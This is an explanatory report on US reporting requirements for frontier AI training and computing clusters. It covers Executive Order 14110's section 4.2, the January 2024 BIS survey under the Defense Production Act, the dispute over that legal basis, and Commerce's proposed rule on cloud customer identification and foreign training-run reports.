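# US reporting duties for frontier AI training and computing infrastructure, from the 2023 executive order to state disclosure laws

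## What Executive Order 14110 asked developers and computing providers to report

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", set out the Biden administration's policy on AI. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

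Most of the order gave work to federal agencies, but in section 4.2 Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from private companies about the largest AI training projects and the machines capable of running them. Developers would describe the models they trained (developer-side reporting). Owners of large computing clusters would describe their hardware, and cloud companies would describe some of their customers (provider-side reporting). The combination can be called "dual reporting", though the order does not use that term.

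### Operations, clusters and rented chips

Training an AI model uses arithmetic to repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines an operation as one calculation on computer hardware, typically a multiplication or an addition. A model's training compute is the total number of operations in its training run. Regulators favor this measure because more computation has typically meant a more capable model, and because a company can estimate it before the model exists.

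It is easy to confuse a total number of operations with a rate of operations per second. The total measures how much work a customer has done, and the rate measures how fast the hardware can work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that links them:

training compute = peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips

Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the order's main threshold, would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100s (then among the best AI chips on the market) running for 90 days at 34% utilization. Utilization is the share of their theoretical peak performance that the chips reach in practice.

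Chips on that scale are spread across many computers. A computing cluster is a group of these computers networked to work on one task, and a data center is the facility that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Few AI developers build their own data centers. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most AI development runs on rented chips that customers use remotely, and three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold most of the data centers outside China that can train large models. This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies servers, storage and networking, and the customer decides what to run on them.

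### Why a government might want a second source

If only developers report, the government has to trust their figures. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing. Cloud providers, however, already keep their own records of the same activity to bill customers for it.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published in the same month as the order, argued that compute providers are a "natural checkpoint" for any rule that applies above a compute threshold. Providers charge by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the chip can convert chip-hours into operations. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify who their customers were before renting them advanced AI chips.

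Suppose a developer tells the government that its latest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half the threshold, but its cloud provider's invoices show 60,000 H100s in use for 90 days. At the utilization assumed above, those chips would have performed roughly 10^26 operations, so an official would have reason to ask about the discrepancy.

The official would not yet have proof, because invoices show only what a customer could have computed, and an estimate of actual use depends on the utilization one assumes. Providers can narrow the estimate with readings from the chips' performance counters or, more roughly, from power consumption. Even an exact count can exceed an honestly reported figure, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares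 a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A customer's total also doesn't show whether the computation went into one large model or several small ones. The provider would need to classify the workloads to find out, which Heim and colleagues think is likely feasible for large training runs without reading the customer's code.

Evasion is a bigger worry. A customer can split its training between several providers, each of which sees only its own part. Some of the largest developers are also not ordinary cloud customers. Google trains on its own hardware, while OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. Heim and colleagues write that in such cases both parties gain from rapid progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. The provider's report is then much less useful as a check on the developer's.

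Researchers have since developed more demanding versions of the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines "compute accounting" as a process in which an inspector measures all the AI compute an organization used, then tests whether its declared uses add up to nearly all of it. Audits of each cloud customer's compute use were still only a proposal in September 2026, when *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommended them for possible future limits on foreign cloud providers.

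Provider records could help the authorities enforce safety laws as well as catch false figures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues for reports from both cloud companies and developers because the authorities can penalize only the violations they learn about, and knowing who owns the chips reveals little about who is using them. The paper also concedes the serious risk that a government office holding all this information would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and foreign spies.

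### The three reporting duties

The developer reporting duty in section 4.2(a)(i) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, covers companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that stop users from reaching these abilities.

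These companies were to keep the government informed, on an ongoing basis, about:

- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owns and who possesses the model's weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response.

The reporting duty was due to start after 90 days, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of Commerce, had 270 days to write guidance for red-team tests. Until the guidance was ready, companies were to report any red-team tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

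Section 4.2(a)(ii) required any company, individual or other entity that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. It did not require them to report who was using the cluster or for what.

Under section 4.2(c), a US IaaS provider would report to Commerce whenever a foreign person did business with it to train a large AI model that could be used in malicious cyber activity. At a minimum, the report would identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would send the same information to the US provider, which would pass it on to Commerce and cut off any reseller that failed to report. Section 4.2(d) added identity checks for all those resellers' foreign customers, whether or not they trained AI models, with records of their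 names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses.

The duties rested on two statutes, which explains much of their design. For developers and cluster owners, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the executive demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that took on the job, quoted the DPA in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), which says the president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The DPA applies whether or not the customer is foreign.

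The cloud duty was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president broad control over dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. In his letter notifying Congress, Biden tied the duty to an existing emergency over malicious cyber activity. This legal basis explains why a report otherwise about AI training had odd wording about cyber misuse and didn't mention American customers. Heim and colleagues saw weaknesses in both statutes. They doubted that a power to survey industry could support permanent information-sharing and verification, and they expected critics to object to a cloud rule that depended on a perpetual emergency.

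### The interim thresholds

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to write the technical definitions and update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary issued them, the numerical thresholds in section 4.2(b) applied.

A developer had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer (whole-number) or floating-point (fractional) operations. Because both kinds counted, a developer could not stay under the threshold by switching from one kind of arithmetic to the other. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Compute is a reasonable proxy for risk in general-purpose systems but a poorer one in narrow systems, and a specialized biology model could be dangerous with far less compute. The lower threshold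 fits awkwardly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires broad training data, but the interim test applied to "any model".

A cluster counted if it met three conditions together:

- its machines stood in a single data center;
- networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", meaning directly or through other machines in the group;
- its theoretical maximum for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

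On that wording, two data centers with half the capacity each would not count, even if one company used both for the same model.

For the cloud providers' reporting duty to apply, training the customer's model had to use more than 10^26 operations and run on a cluster that met this test. This duty had no lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

The model and cluster thresholds did not match well, because a developer could train a reportable model on a cluster that its owner did not have to report. A cluster at the threshold would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full capacity, or in about 34 days at 34% utilization. Spreading the same run over 90 days at 34% utilization lowers the required peak to roughly 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second, well below the cluster threshold. If the developer was a foreign cloud customer, the provider would not have had to report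 the run either. Heim and colleagues noted that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models, but they still thought it useful for finding the main companies involved.

### Whether the order called for a comparison

Section 4.2 contains no instruction to check developers' reports against computing providers' records. The word "verify" appears in 4.2(a), where Commerce was to verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", and in 4.2(d), which concerns customers' identities. The idea of cross-checking came from analysts. Heim and colleagues observed that the order specified no method for verifying what developers reported, and proposed that cloud providers do it.

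The reports the order described would also have been hard to compare. Heim and colleagues say that developers had to report their total training compute, but that figure is not on the order's list. The number of operations determined whether a company had to report, and the required items covered training activities, weights and tests. Commerce could surely have asked for the total as part of "activities related to training", but the order did not explicitly require it.

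The cluster reports gave capacity, not use. A cluster at the threshold could in theory perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for some thirty runs of 10^26. An official could use that limit to catch a developer who claimed an impossibly large run, but not one who understated a run's size, which is the more likely lie.

The cloud reports would have been the most useful for cross-checking because they linked a named customer to a particular training run. But they covered only foreign customers, and BIS later described its collection under the DPA as coming from "U.S. companies". An American developer renting from an American cloud company would have filed its own report, but the provider would not have reported on that customer. Heim and colleagues wanted to close this gap by extending customer checks to domestic developers of frontier models.

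### From an order to a binding rule

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so this one did not itself oblige any company to report anything when it was signed on 30 October 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector. To require companies to report, Commerce had to use the powers that Congress had granted in the two statutes.

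It could do so through a mandatory survey under the DPA or through a regulation. A survey binds the companies that receive it, and an agency can send one fairly quickly. A regulation takes longer but reaches everyone who meets its criteria. The agency normally begins by publishing a proposed rule for comment. BIS published one on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. Only a final rule has legal force. A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but undoing a final rule usually takes another round of rulemaking.

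The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to "require" the reports from developers and cluster owners, and BIS sent out its survey two days before the deadline. For cloud companies, Commerce only had to "propose" regulations by the same date, and to propose the identity checks for resellers' customers within 180 days, by 27 April 2024. Section 4.2 set no date for a final cloud rule, so Commerce could meet every deadline in the section without any cloud provider having to report a customer.

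## The January 2024 mandatory survey and what it collected

BIS issued its survey on Friday, 26 January 2024, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a news article reposted by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, quotes her as saying that companies would have to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and give it their safety data for review. She did not say when the duty would begin or what the government would do with the information. The article suggested that officials might be the first to know when OpenAI started serious work on GPT-5.

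The January 2024 survey is the only compulsory collection under section 4.2 known to have taken place, and it was probably more limited than Raimondo suggested. BIS sent a questionnaire, which captures what a company has done or is planning when it answers. When BIS proposed regular reports in September 2024, it said in its Federal Register notice that companies that had completed the survey would need to report any changes since then. That suggests nobody had been collecting those changes in the meantime.

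### How section 705 compels an answer

The survey used section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from "any person", as far as this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. Section 705 is in Title VII and is separate from the act's best-known powers, in Title I, which let the government make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders.

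Part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the survey procedure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces it for companies that receive its surveys. Before sending a survey, BIS must determine its purpose, confirm that the purpose falls within the DPA, and check that no existing authoritative source can provide adequate data. It then sends each recipient a letter with a deadline. The recipient must answer completely, and a company that gives totals where BIS asked for details has not complied. A non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering, which would matter to a cloud company that had promised its customers secrecy.

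BIS can exempt some recipients, including companies with no physical presence in the United States and those in business for less than a year. It can also grant extra time, generally no more than two weeks, but the original deadline stands while it considers the request.

If a company still doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who willfully fails to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that can afford a frontier training run could easily pay the fine, so the court order and the threat of prison are the stronger reasons to comply.

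A survey binds only its recipients, so a developer that BIS had overlooked did not have to report. That was a serious gap if the aim was to find out who was training the largest models.

BIS treats everything a company submits as confidential, and Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing it unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Companies can therefore be fairly candid about unreleased models, but outsiders have to rely on the general descriptions officials choose to give.

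### What BIS asked and what companies reported

According to the September notice, the survey went to companies that BIS had "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". BIS did not name the companies or explain how it had identified them. Including planned models was important because, according to the same notice, the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". A survey limited to finished models above the threshold might have had no recipients.

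Officials described the questions only in outline. BIS wrote that the survey collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", the part of the order that covers both developers and cluster owners. Thea Rozman-Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce at BIS, told a House subcommittee on 8 May that the survey asked AI developers how they were building advanced models and what they were doing to keep them safe and secure (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024). It is unclear from these accounts how detailed the questions were, or whether, for instance, BIS asked for each model's total training compute, which the order had not explicitly required.

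The evidence that companies answered the survey comes from official statements that became more definite over the year. Three days after BIS issued the survey, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" information about them. This described a duty, and few companies, if any, had probably answered by then. In May, Rozman-Kendler listed the survey among the projects Commerce was still working on and spoke of what it would provide "when completed". By September, BIS wrote that it had collected the information.

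The fullest account of the answers is a sentence in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on 30 October. It says that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters "they possess" that were capable of such training. The U.S. Department of Commerce published a nearly identical sentence, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The administration was listing its achievements in both statements, but they specify the kinds of information received and fit what BIS had said in September.

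Some later accounts claim more than this. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the survey "found" that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met strict standards. MeriTalk drew on a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which made that claim about the future reports under the proposed rule and attributed no findings to the survey.

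### Whether the survey reached cluster owners

The notice describes a survey of companies that develop models, but other accounts also include companies that supply computing power. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in September 2024 that Commerce had already collected responses from "major AI developers and compute providers". In the same testimony, Rozman-Kendler first described a survey of "frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) developers and computing cluster providers" and then one of "U.S. AI developers".

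Separating what the survey asked from who received it resolves part of the conflict. BIS very probably asked about clusters. Its notice says that the survey responded to the requirements of section 4.2(a), which include cluster reports, and the White House said in January that the developers "must likewise report" large clusters and in October that they had done so. Neither White House statement names the survey. Mayer Brown, another law firm, inferred in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) that the January statement referred to it, and the dates and legal authority are consistent with that reading.

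It is much less certain that BIS surveyed any company solely because it owned a cluster. Both White House statements concern developers that also have clusters. The notice also suggests that BIS may not have questioned some cluster owners by then, since it says the proposed rule would apply to companies that had completed the survey and to "any other companies" with large models or clusters. One phrase in Rozman-Kendler's testimony and a law firm's summary suggest otherwise, but neither identifies a provider that received the survey without also developing models.

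The most likely explanation is that some recipients were both developers and providers. Google, for example, develops models and rents out computing power, so an official could accurately call it either one. If so, the BIS survey went to developers and included questions about clusters. A company that owned a large cluster but trained no models would not have received it, even though the order covered that company.

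Even if OpenAI and Microsoft both received the survey, BIS could have compared OpenAI's training plans only with the capacity of Microsoft's clusters. No official account of the survey includes a question to Microsoft about how much computing OpenAI had used.

### What the government has not disclosed

The official statements do not give the number of companies that received or answered the survey. The notice estimates that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the reporting thresholds in September 2024, but the number of respondents may have been different. The survey also covered companies that were only planning large models, and BIS could have missed others that qualified.

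The estimate is oddly vague, given that BIS had already collected answers from the industry. BIS may have wanted to protect confidential information, or the survey may not have given it a firm count. The zero can be consistent with the White House's October statement that companies had reported clusters capable of training powerful models. A cluster below the order's threshold could still train a reportable model, and the White House did not say that any of the clusters exceeded the threshold.

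Officials also did not say whether any company had reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS supported its statement that the threshold exceeded virtually all models in use with a public count by Epoch AI, an independent research group, rather than with survey data. Readers therefore learned nothing about unreleased models, which only the survey could have revealed.

It is also unclear how BIS used the answers. Rozman-Kendler said in May that the data would inform safety and security standards for frontier models. The September notice cites no result from the survey, even where one would have strengthened the case for the new rule. In its press release that month, BIS called the exercise a "pilot survey", a term neither Raimondo nor the White House had used in January. The survey may well have shaped the proposed quarterly system, but BIS did not say how.

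It is not known whether BIS kept, analyzed or destroyed the answers after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation did not make them public, because the confidentiality rule comes from the DPA, not the order.

### Requests for the records

On 14 November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, made the first request for the government's files. It asked Commerce under the Freedom of Information Act for records showing what authority the department had to demand reports from AI developers, and for emails about AI and the DPA to and from Raimondo and other officials. Commerce extended its deadline by ten working days and said it could not search the files of whoever was supervising the work on section 4.2 unless the group supplied a name or job title.

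The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) sued on 10 January, after Commerce had missed its deadline and produced nothing. The foundation asked the court only to make Commerce and NIST process the requests and release the records, not to decide whether the DPA covered AI reporting. The suit could not have been about companies' answers to the survey, because BIS did not issue it until sixteen days later.

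On 23 July 2024, Holmes (2024) filed *AI disclosures*, a request through the public-records website MuckRock for everything that companies had sent Commerce under section 4.2, which would cover their survey answers. The request named Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. These companies are plausible recipients of the survey, but the request is not evidence that BIS had contacted them.

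NIST logged the request and replied with an attachment, but the request's public page shows no company submissions. NIST may have been the wrong office, since BIS ran the survey. A request to BIS would probably have failed too, because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold records that another statute forbids them to disclose, and section 705(d) appears to impose such a ban.

### The dispute over using the Defense Production Act

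Republicans in Congress objected to the legal basis before BIS sent the survey. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the DPA inconsistent and concerning. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that she complained he had invoked it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

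Others argued that the law had nothing to do with overseeing AI. Twenty states, led by Utah's attorney general Sean Reyes, wrote to Raimondo that the DPA lets the government promote and prioritize production but does not make it a gatekeeper. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Letter for the Record* (2024) quotes their letter to support its view that the administration was stretching a coercive power to regulate without Congress. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a House Oversight subcommittee, asked "What does this have to do with defense production?" at a 2024 hearing, according to a transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

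Representative Jay Obernolte raised the objection with Raimondo in person in June 2024. He said that Congress had intended the DPA to secure munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that the AI companies were not part of the defense supply chain. Raimondo answered that defense now depended on technologies such as AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) argued that her answer was irrelevant because the act exists to increase domestic production when critical defense goods run short, and AI reporting would neither increase production nor remedy any shortage.

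This describes the DPA's production powers well, but section 705 expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of the industrial base, and the passages that BIS quoted require neither a war nor a shortage. The act also defines "national defense" broadly. Even the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, which opposes using the DPA for AI, quotes a definition that includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

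BIS could also point to its past practice. Rozman-Kendler testified that Commerce had carried out more than 60 industry assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years, on subjects including healthcare products, footwear, satellite imagery and semiconductors. During the AI survey, the department was also asking carmakers, biomedical companies and others about the older types of computer chip in their products. If those companies were legitimate subjects for a defense survey, AI developers would seem to be too.

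The precedents support the survey itself better than they support everything the government hoped to do with it. A 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics led to Senate hearings and changes in the law, but those changes concerned how the government tested and bought electronics. Rozman-Kendler expected the AI survey to help produce "guardrails and common-sense standards" for developers in general. She argued that such standards would encourage the use of AI in defense and critical infrastructure, which is a reasonable but looser link to the DPA. Congress had also specifically told Commerce to use the DPA for a recent microelectronics survey, whereas the AI survey came from a presidential order.

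In its September notice, BIS gave a more direct defense rationale. The military's suppliers would need advanced models that were available, reliable and secure against cyberattack, and the government needed to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. By that reasoning, even red-team results about biological weapons could help officials judge what the defense industry should invest in. The argument is strongest for questions about cybersecurity and reliability. It is weaker for questions about dangerous capabilities, because almost any powerful technology could help an adversary, so the same argument could justify reporting duties for nearly all of them.

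Opponents also had practical objections. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*, Neil Chilson, a witness at a House hearing, warned that companies might keep their models below the threshold to avoid giving the government sensitive data. This is possible, but it was a prediction, and a company would do this only if it valued its secrecy more than the advantages of a larger model.

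Some supporters of using the DPA in AI policy agreed that the law needed changes. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called the act one of the most important potential tools for governing AI but said it would be more effective if updated.

The statute's text gives BIS the stronger argument on a single survey. It is a weaker basis for requiring reports without an end date, which Heim and colleagues questioned. Rozman-Kendler told the subcommittee that the power would expire unless Congress renewed it by 30 September 2025. According to *Mission Critical* (2024), a summary by the financial industry association SIFMA, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Blaine Luetkemeyer, said at the same hearing that the DPA deserved renewal but that many of its newer uses had little to do with its original purpose.

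## The proposed rule on cloud customers and foreign training runs

The Department of Commerce published the proposed rule for cloud companies on 29 January 2024, three days after BIS issued its survey. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) fills 38 pages of the Federal Register, most of them not about AI. Commerce had been working since 2021 on a way to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The duty to report foreign training runs was a late addition and takes up one of the rule's eleven sections.

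### The 2021 order behind the rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The order responded to attackers who rented servers from American cloud companies, used them against American targets, and moved to other servers before investigators could get the records. Some attackers bought the service through foreign resellers, which might not know who their customers were and were harder to reach with legal demands.

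The order required Commerce to propose rules that would make US providers verify their foreign customers' identities. It also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts linked to attacks and exempt providers that already had good security practices.

On 24 September 2021 Commerce asked the public how to do this and received 21 comments. Providers said they collected no standard set of data from new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but some predicted that capable hackers would get around them. Commerce took some of the advice, dropping the idea of collecting national identification numbers and agreeing that a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company would not count as a US provider.

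More than two years passed before Commerce proposed a rule. By then, Biden's order had extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers and added the reports on AI training (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Commerce put both requirements into one proposal, although a hacker may need only one cheap server for a week, while a company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of expensive chips for months.

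### How a provider would identify a customer

Each US provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. Mayer Brown (2024) compares these programs to those banks have long had. US resellers of cloud services would need one too, but they could adopt their supplier's program instead of writing their own.

The provider would first determine whether the customer was foreign. The proposed definition of a US person covers citizens, permanent residents, entities organized under US law, and anyone located in the United States. A French citizen would therefore count as a US person while in Boston but not while in Paris.

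If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to look at its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. A single foreign beneficial owner would subject an American company's account to the identity checks.

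Providers would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish who a customer was, and could not just accept the customer's claim to be American. Commerce did not say what evidence would be enough.

From a foreign customer, the provider would collect:

- the customer's full name, address and place of incorporation, and the names of any beneficial owners;
- the locations from which the customer would use the service;
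- payment details, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the IP addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each use.

The notice is inconsistent about which customers would have to supply this information. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones. The rule's text requires the full list only from potential foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Either way, a provider would have to ask every new customer enough questions to tell foreign customers from domestic ones.

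The provider would then verify the foreign customer's identity before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods, or both, as long as it formed a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. The program would also have to specify when the provider would refuse or close an account, and how a legitimate customer who failed the check could get help. Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

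Commerce wanted these programs to be "risk-based", so a small web host would not need the same procedures as Amazon. But Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* points out that under this approach, Commerce could find a program inadequate even if it met every specific requirement, because it did not properly address the risks of that provider's business.

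### Resellers, certifications and exemptions

A US provider could do business only with foreign resellers that had equivalent identification programs, and would have to give Commerce a reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not running its program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

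Every provider would send Commerce a certification form when it set up its program, and again each year. The form would list the provider's foreign resellers and give the number of foreign accounts whose holders it had not verified. It would also describe the provider's tools for detecting malicious activity and for detecting training runs that might produce a reportable AI model. Commerce could inspect a provider's program, assess its compliance and request an audit.

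Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". They would have to watch for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them. A board of directors or senior manager would have to approve the program. When deciding on an application, Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared threat information through an industry consortium.

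The exemption would not remove the duty to report foreign training runs. An exempt provider could therefore have to report a customer's owners, address and payment details even though the rule had not required it to collect them when the customer signed up.

The rule also contained two "special measures" from the 2021 order. Commerce could prohibit or restrict accounts held by people in a particular foreign country, or by a particular foreign person, if it found reasonable grounds to link them to malicious cyber activity through American cloud services. A measure would last up to a year unless Commerce extended it. The notice contradicts itself on when a measure would take effect. The preamble says 30 days after publication, but the rule's text says no provider would have to act for at least 180 days.

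The special measures depended on evidence of cyberattacks, so the size of a training run would not trigger them. A foreign customer would also not need Commerce's permission to train a large model. The training provision required only notification, although Commerce could ask further questions and review the transaction under separate powers.

### When a training run became reportable

A provider would have to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered AI model.

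Commerce took its definition of knowledge from export control rules. The definition covers both knowing a fact and being aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* reads this as covering willful blindness. A provider that rented 80,000 AI chips to a foreign laboratory could not avoid liability by choosing not to ask what they were for.

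The proposed rule is less clear on whether providers would have had to search for training runs. Its definition of knowledge does not plainly require them to. But the certification form includes questions about detection tools, and according to the preamble, a provider breaks the rule if it fails to report a transaction it "should know" about.

Commerce gave four examples of transactions that would count:

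- a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US provider's computers;
- an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model;
- an American company trains a model for a foreign client, and the model turns out during training to be more capable than planned;
- an American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on computers housed in somebody else's data center, in which case the company doing the training files the report.

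The hardest part was deciding which models qualified. Under Commerce's definition, the duty covered large AI models that could help with aspects of malicious cyber activity and had either the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or other "technical parameters of concern". Commerce's examples of malicious activity include finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing information, choosing targets and spreading disinformation. Almost any competent language model can help someone write a deceptive email, so this list would exclude very few models.

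The technical conditions were supposed to exclude some models from the rule, but Commerce left them for later. It planned to publish them in "interpretive rules" and update them as the technology changed. They might include a threshold for training compute, but the proposed rule contained no number. Biden's order had an interim test of more than 10^26 operations on a large cluster. The preamble refers to the order's criteria, but the proposed text does not include them. Companies were commenting on a reporting duty without knowing which models it would cover.

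### What the report would contain

The preamble describes a report that contains little more than the order's minimum, the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The text of the rule asks for more. Besides the customer's identity, ownership, payment and contact details, the provider would have to give:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- its expected start and completion dates;
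- information about training practices, including the model of AI chip used;
- the policies for protecting the trained weights;
- any security incidents in the past four years that had led to unauthorized access to weights or source code, or to other serious damage.

The provider could estimate the number of operations from its own records. It would presumably have to ask the customer about the last two items, since it has no obvious way of knowing about thefts from the customer's other systems.

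The estimate of operations would have been the most useful figure for checking a developer's account of its own model, but officials would usually have had no such account, because BIS collected developer reports only from American companies. The two sets of reports would have overlapped only in unusual cases, such as when an American subsidiary trained a model for its foreign parent.

A provider would have to file its report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. It would have 15 days to answer follow-up questions and 15 days to correct a mistake after discovering it. A foreign reseller would report to its US provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

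The proposed deadlines for resellers and providers could conflict. The reseller's 15 days could start when it learned about the training run, but the provider's 30 days always started with the transaction. If a reseller discovered a run 40 days after the transaction, it could report on time even though the provider's deadline had already passed.

### One training run from sign-up to report

Suppose a startup in Singapore applies for an account with an American cloud provider on 1 March. Its founder lives in Singapore and owns 40 percent of the company, and no other individual controls it or owns 25 percent or more. The provider collects and verifies the company's and the founder's details, then opens the account.

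On 1 April the startup signs a contract to use 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. By Heim and colleagues' estimate, this is more than enough for a run of 10^26 operations. Suppose also that Commerce has by then made 10^26 operations its technical condition, without the order's extra test for cluster size.

The startup has told the provider that it wants to train a large language model, so the provider has knowledge of a covered transaction. The provider must report by 16 April, even if the training has not begun, because the rule treats a signed agreement as a transaction. If Commerce sends questions on 1 May, the provider must answer by 16 May. If the startup had bought the same service from a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had to report to the provider by 16 April, and the provider to Commerce by 1 May.

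Now suppose the startup is in San Francisco, all its owners are American, and it rents the same chips for the same period to train the same model. Under the cloud rule, the provider would not report this training run. Even if BIS had separately required the startup to describe its model, officials would have had no provider report to compare with the startup's answers.

Ignoring the rule would have carried heavier penalties than ignoring the survey. Under IEEPA, the maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Assuming a price of $2 an hour per chip, the contract above would be worth about $346 million and the maximum civil penalty would be about $691 million. A willful violation could also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

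### What Commerce thought it would cost

The Department of Commerce estimated that the proposed rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with start-up costs spread over ten years. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. Its estimates ran from 25 providers to 1,837. It reached the higher figure by adding every telecommunications reseller in a Census Bureau category, though it conceded that most of them probably did not resell cloud services.

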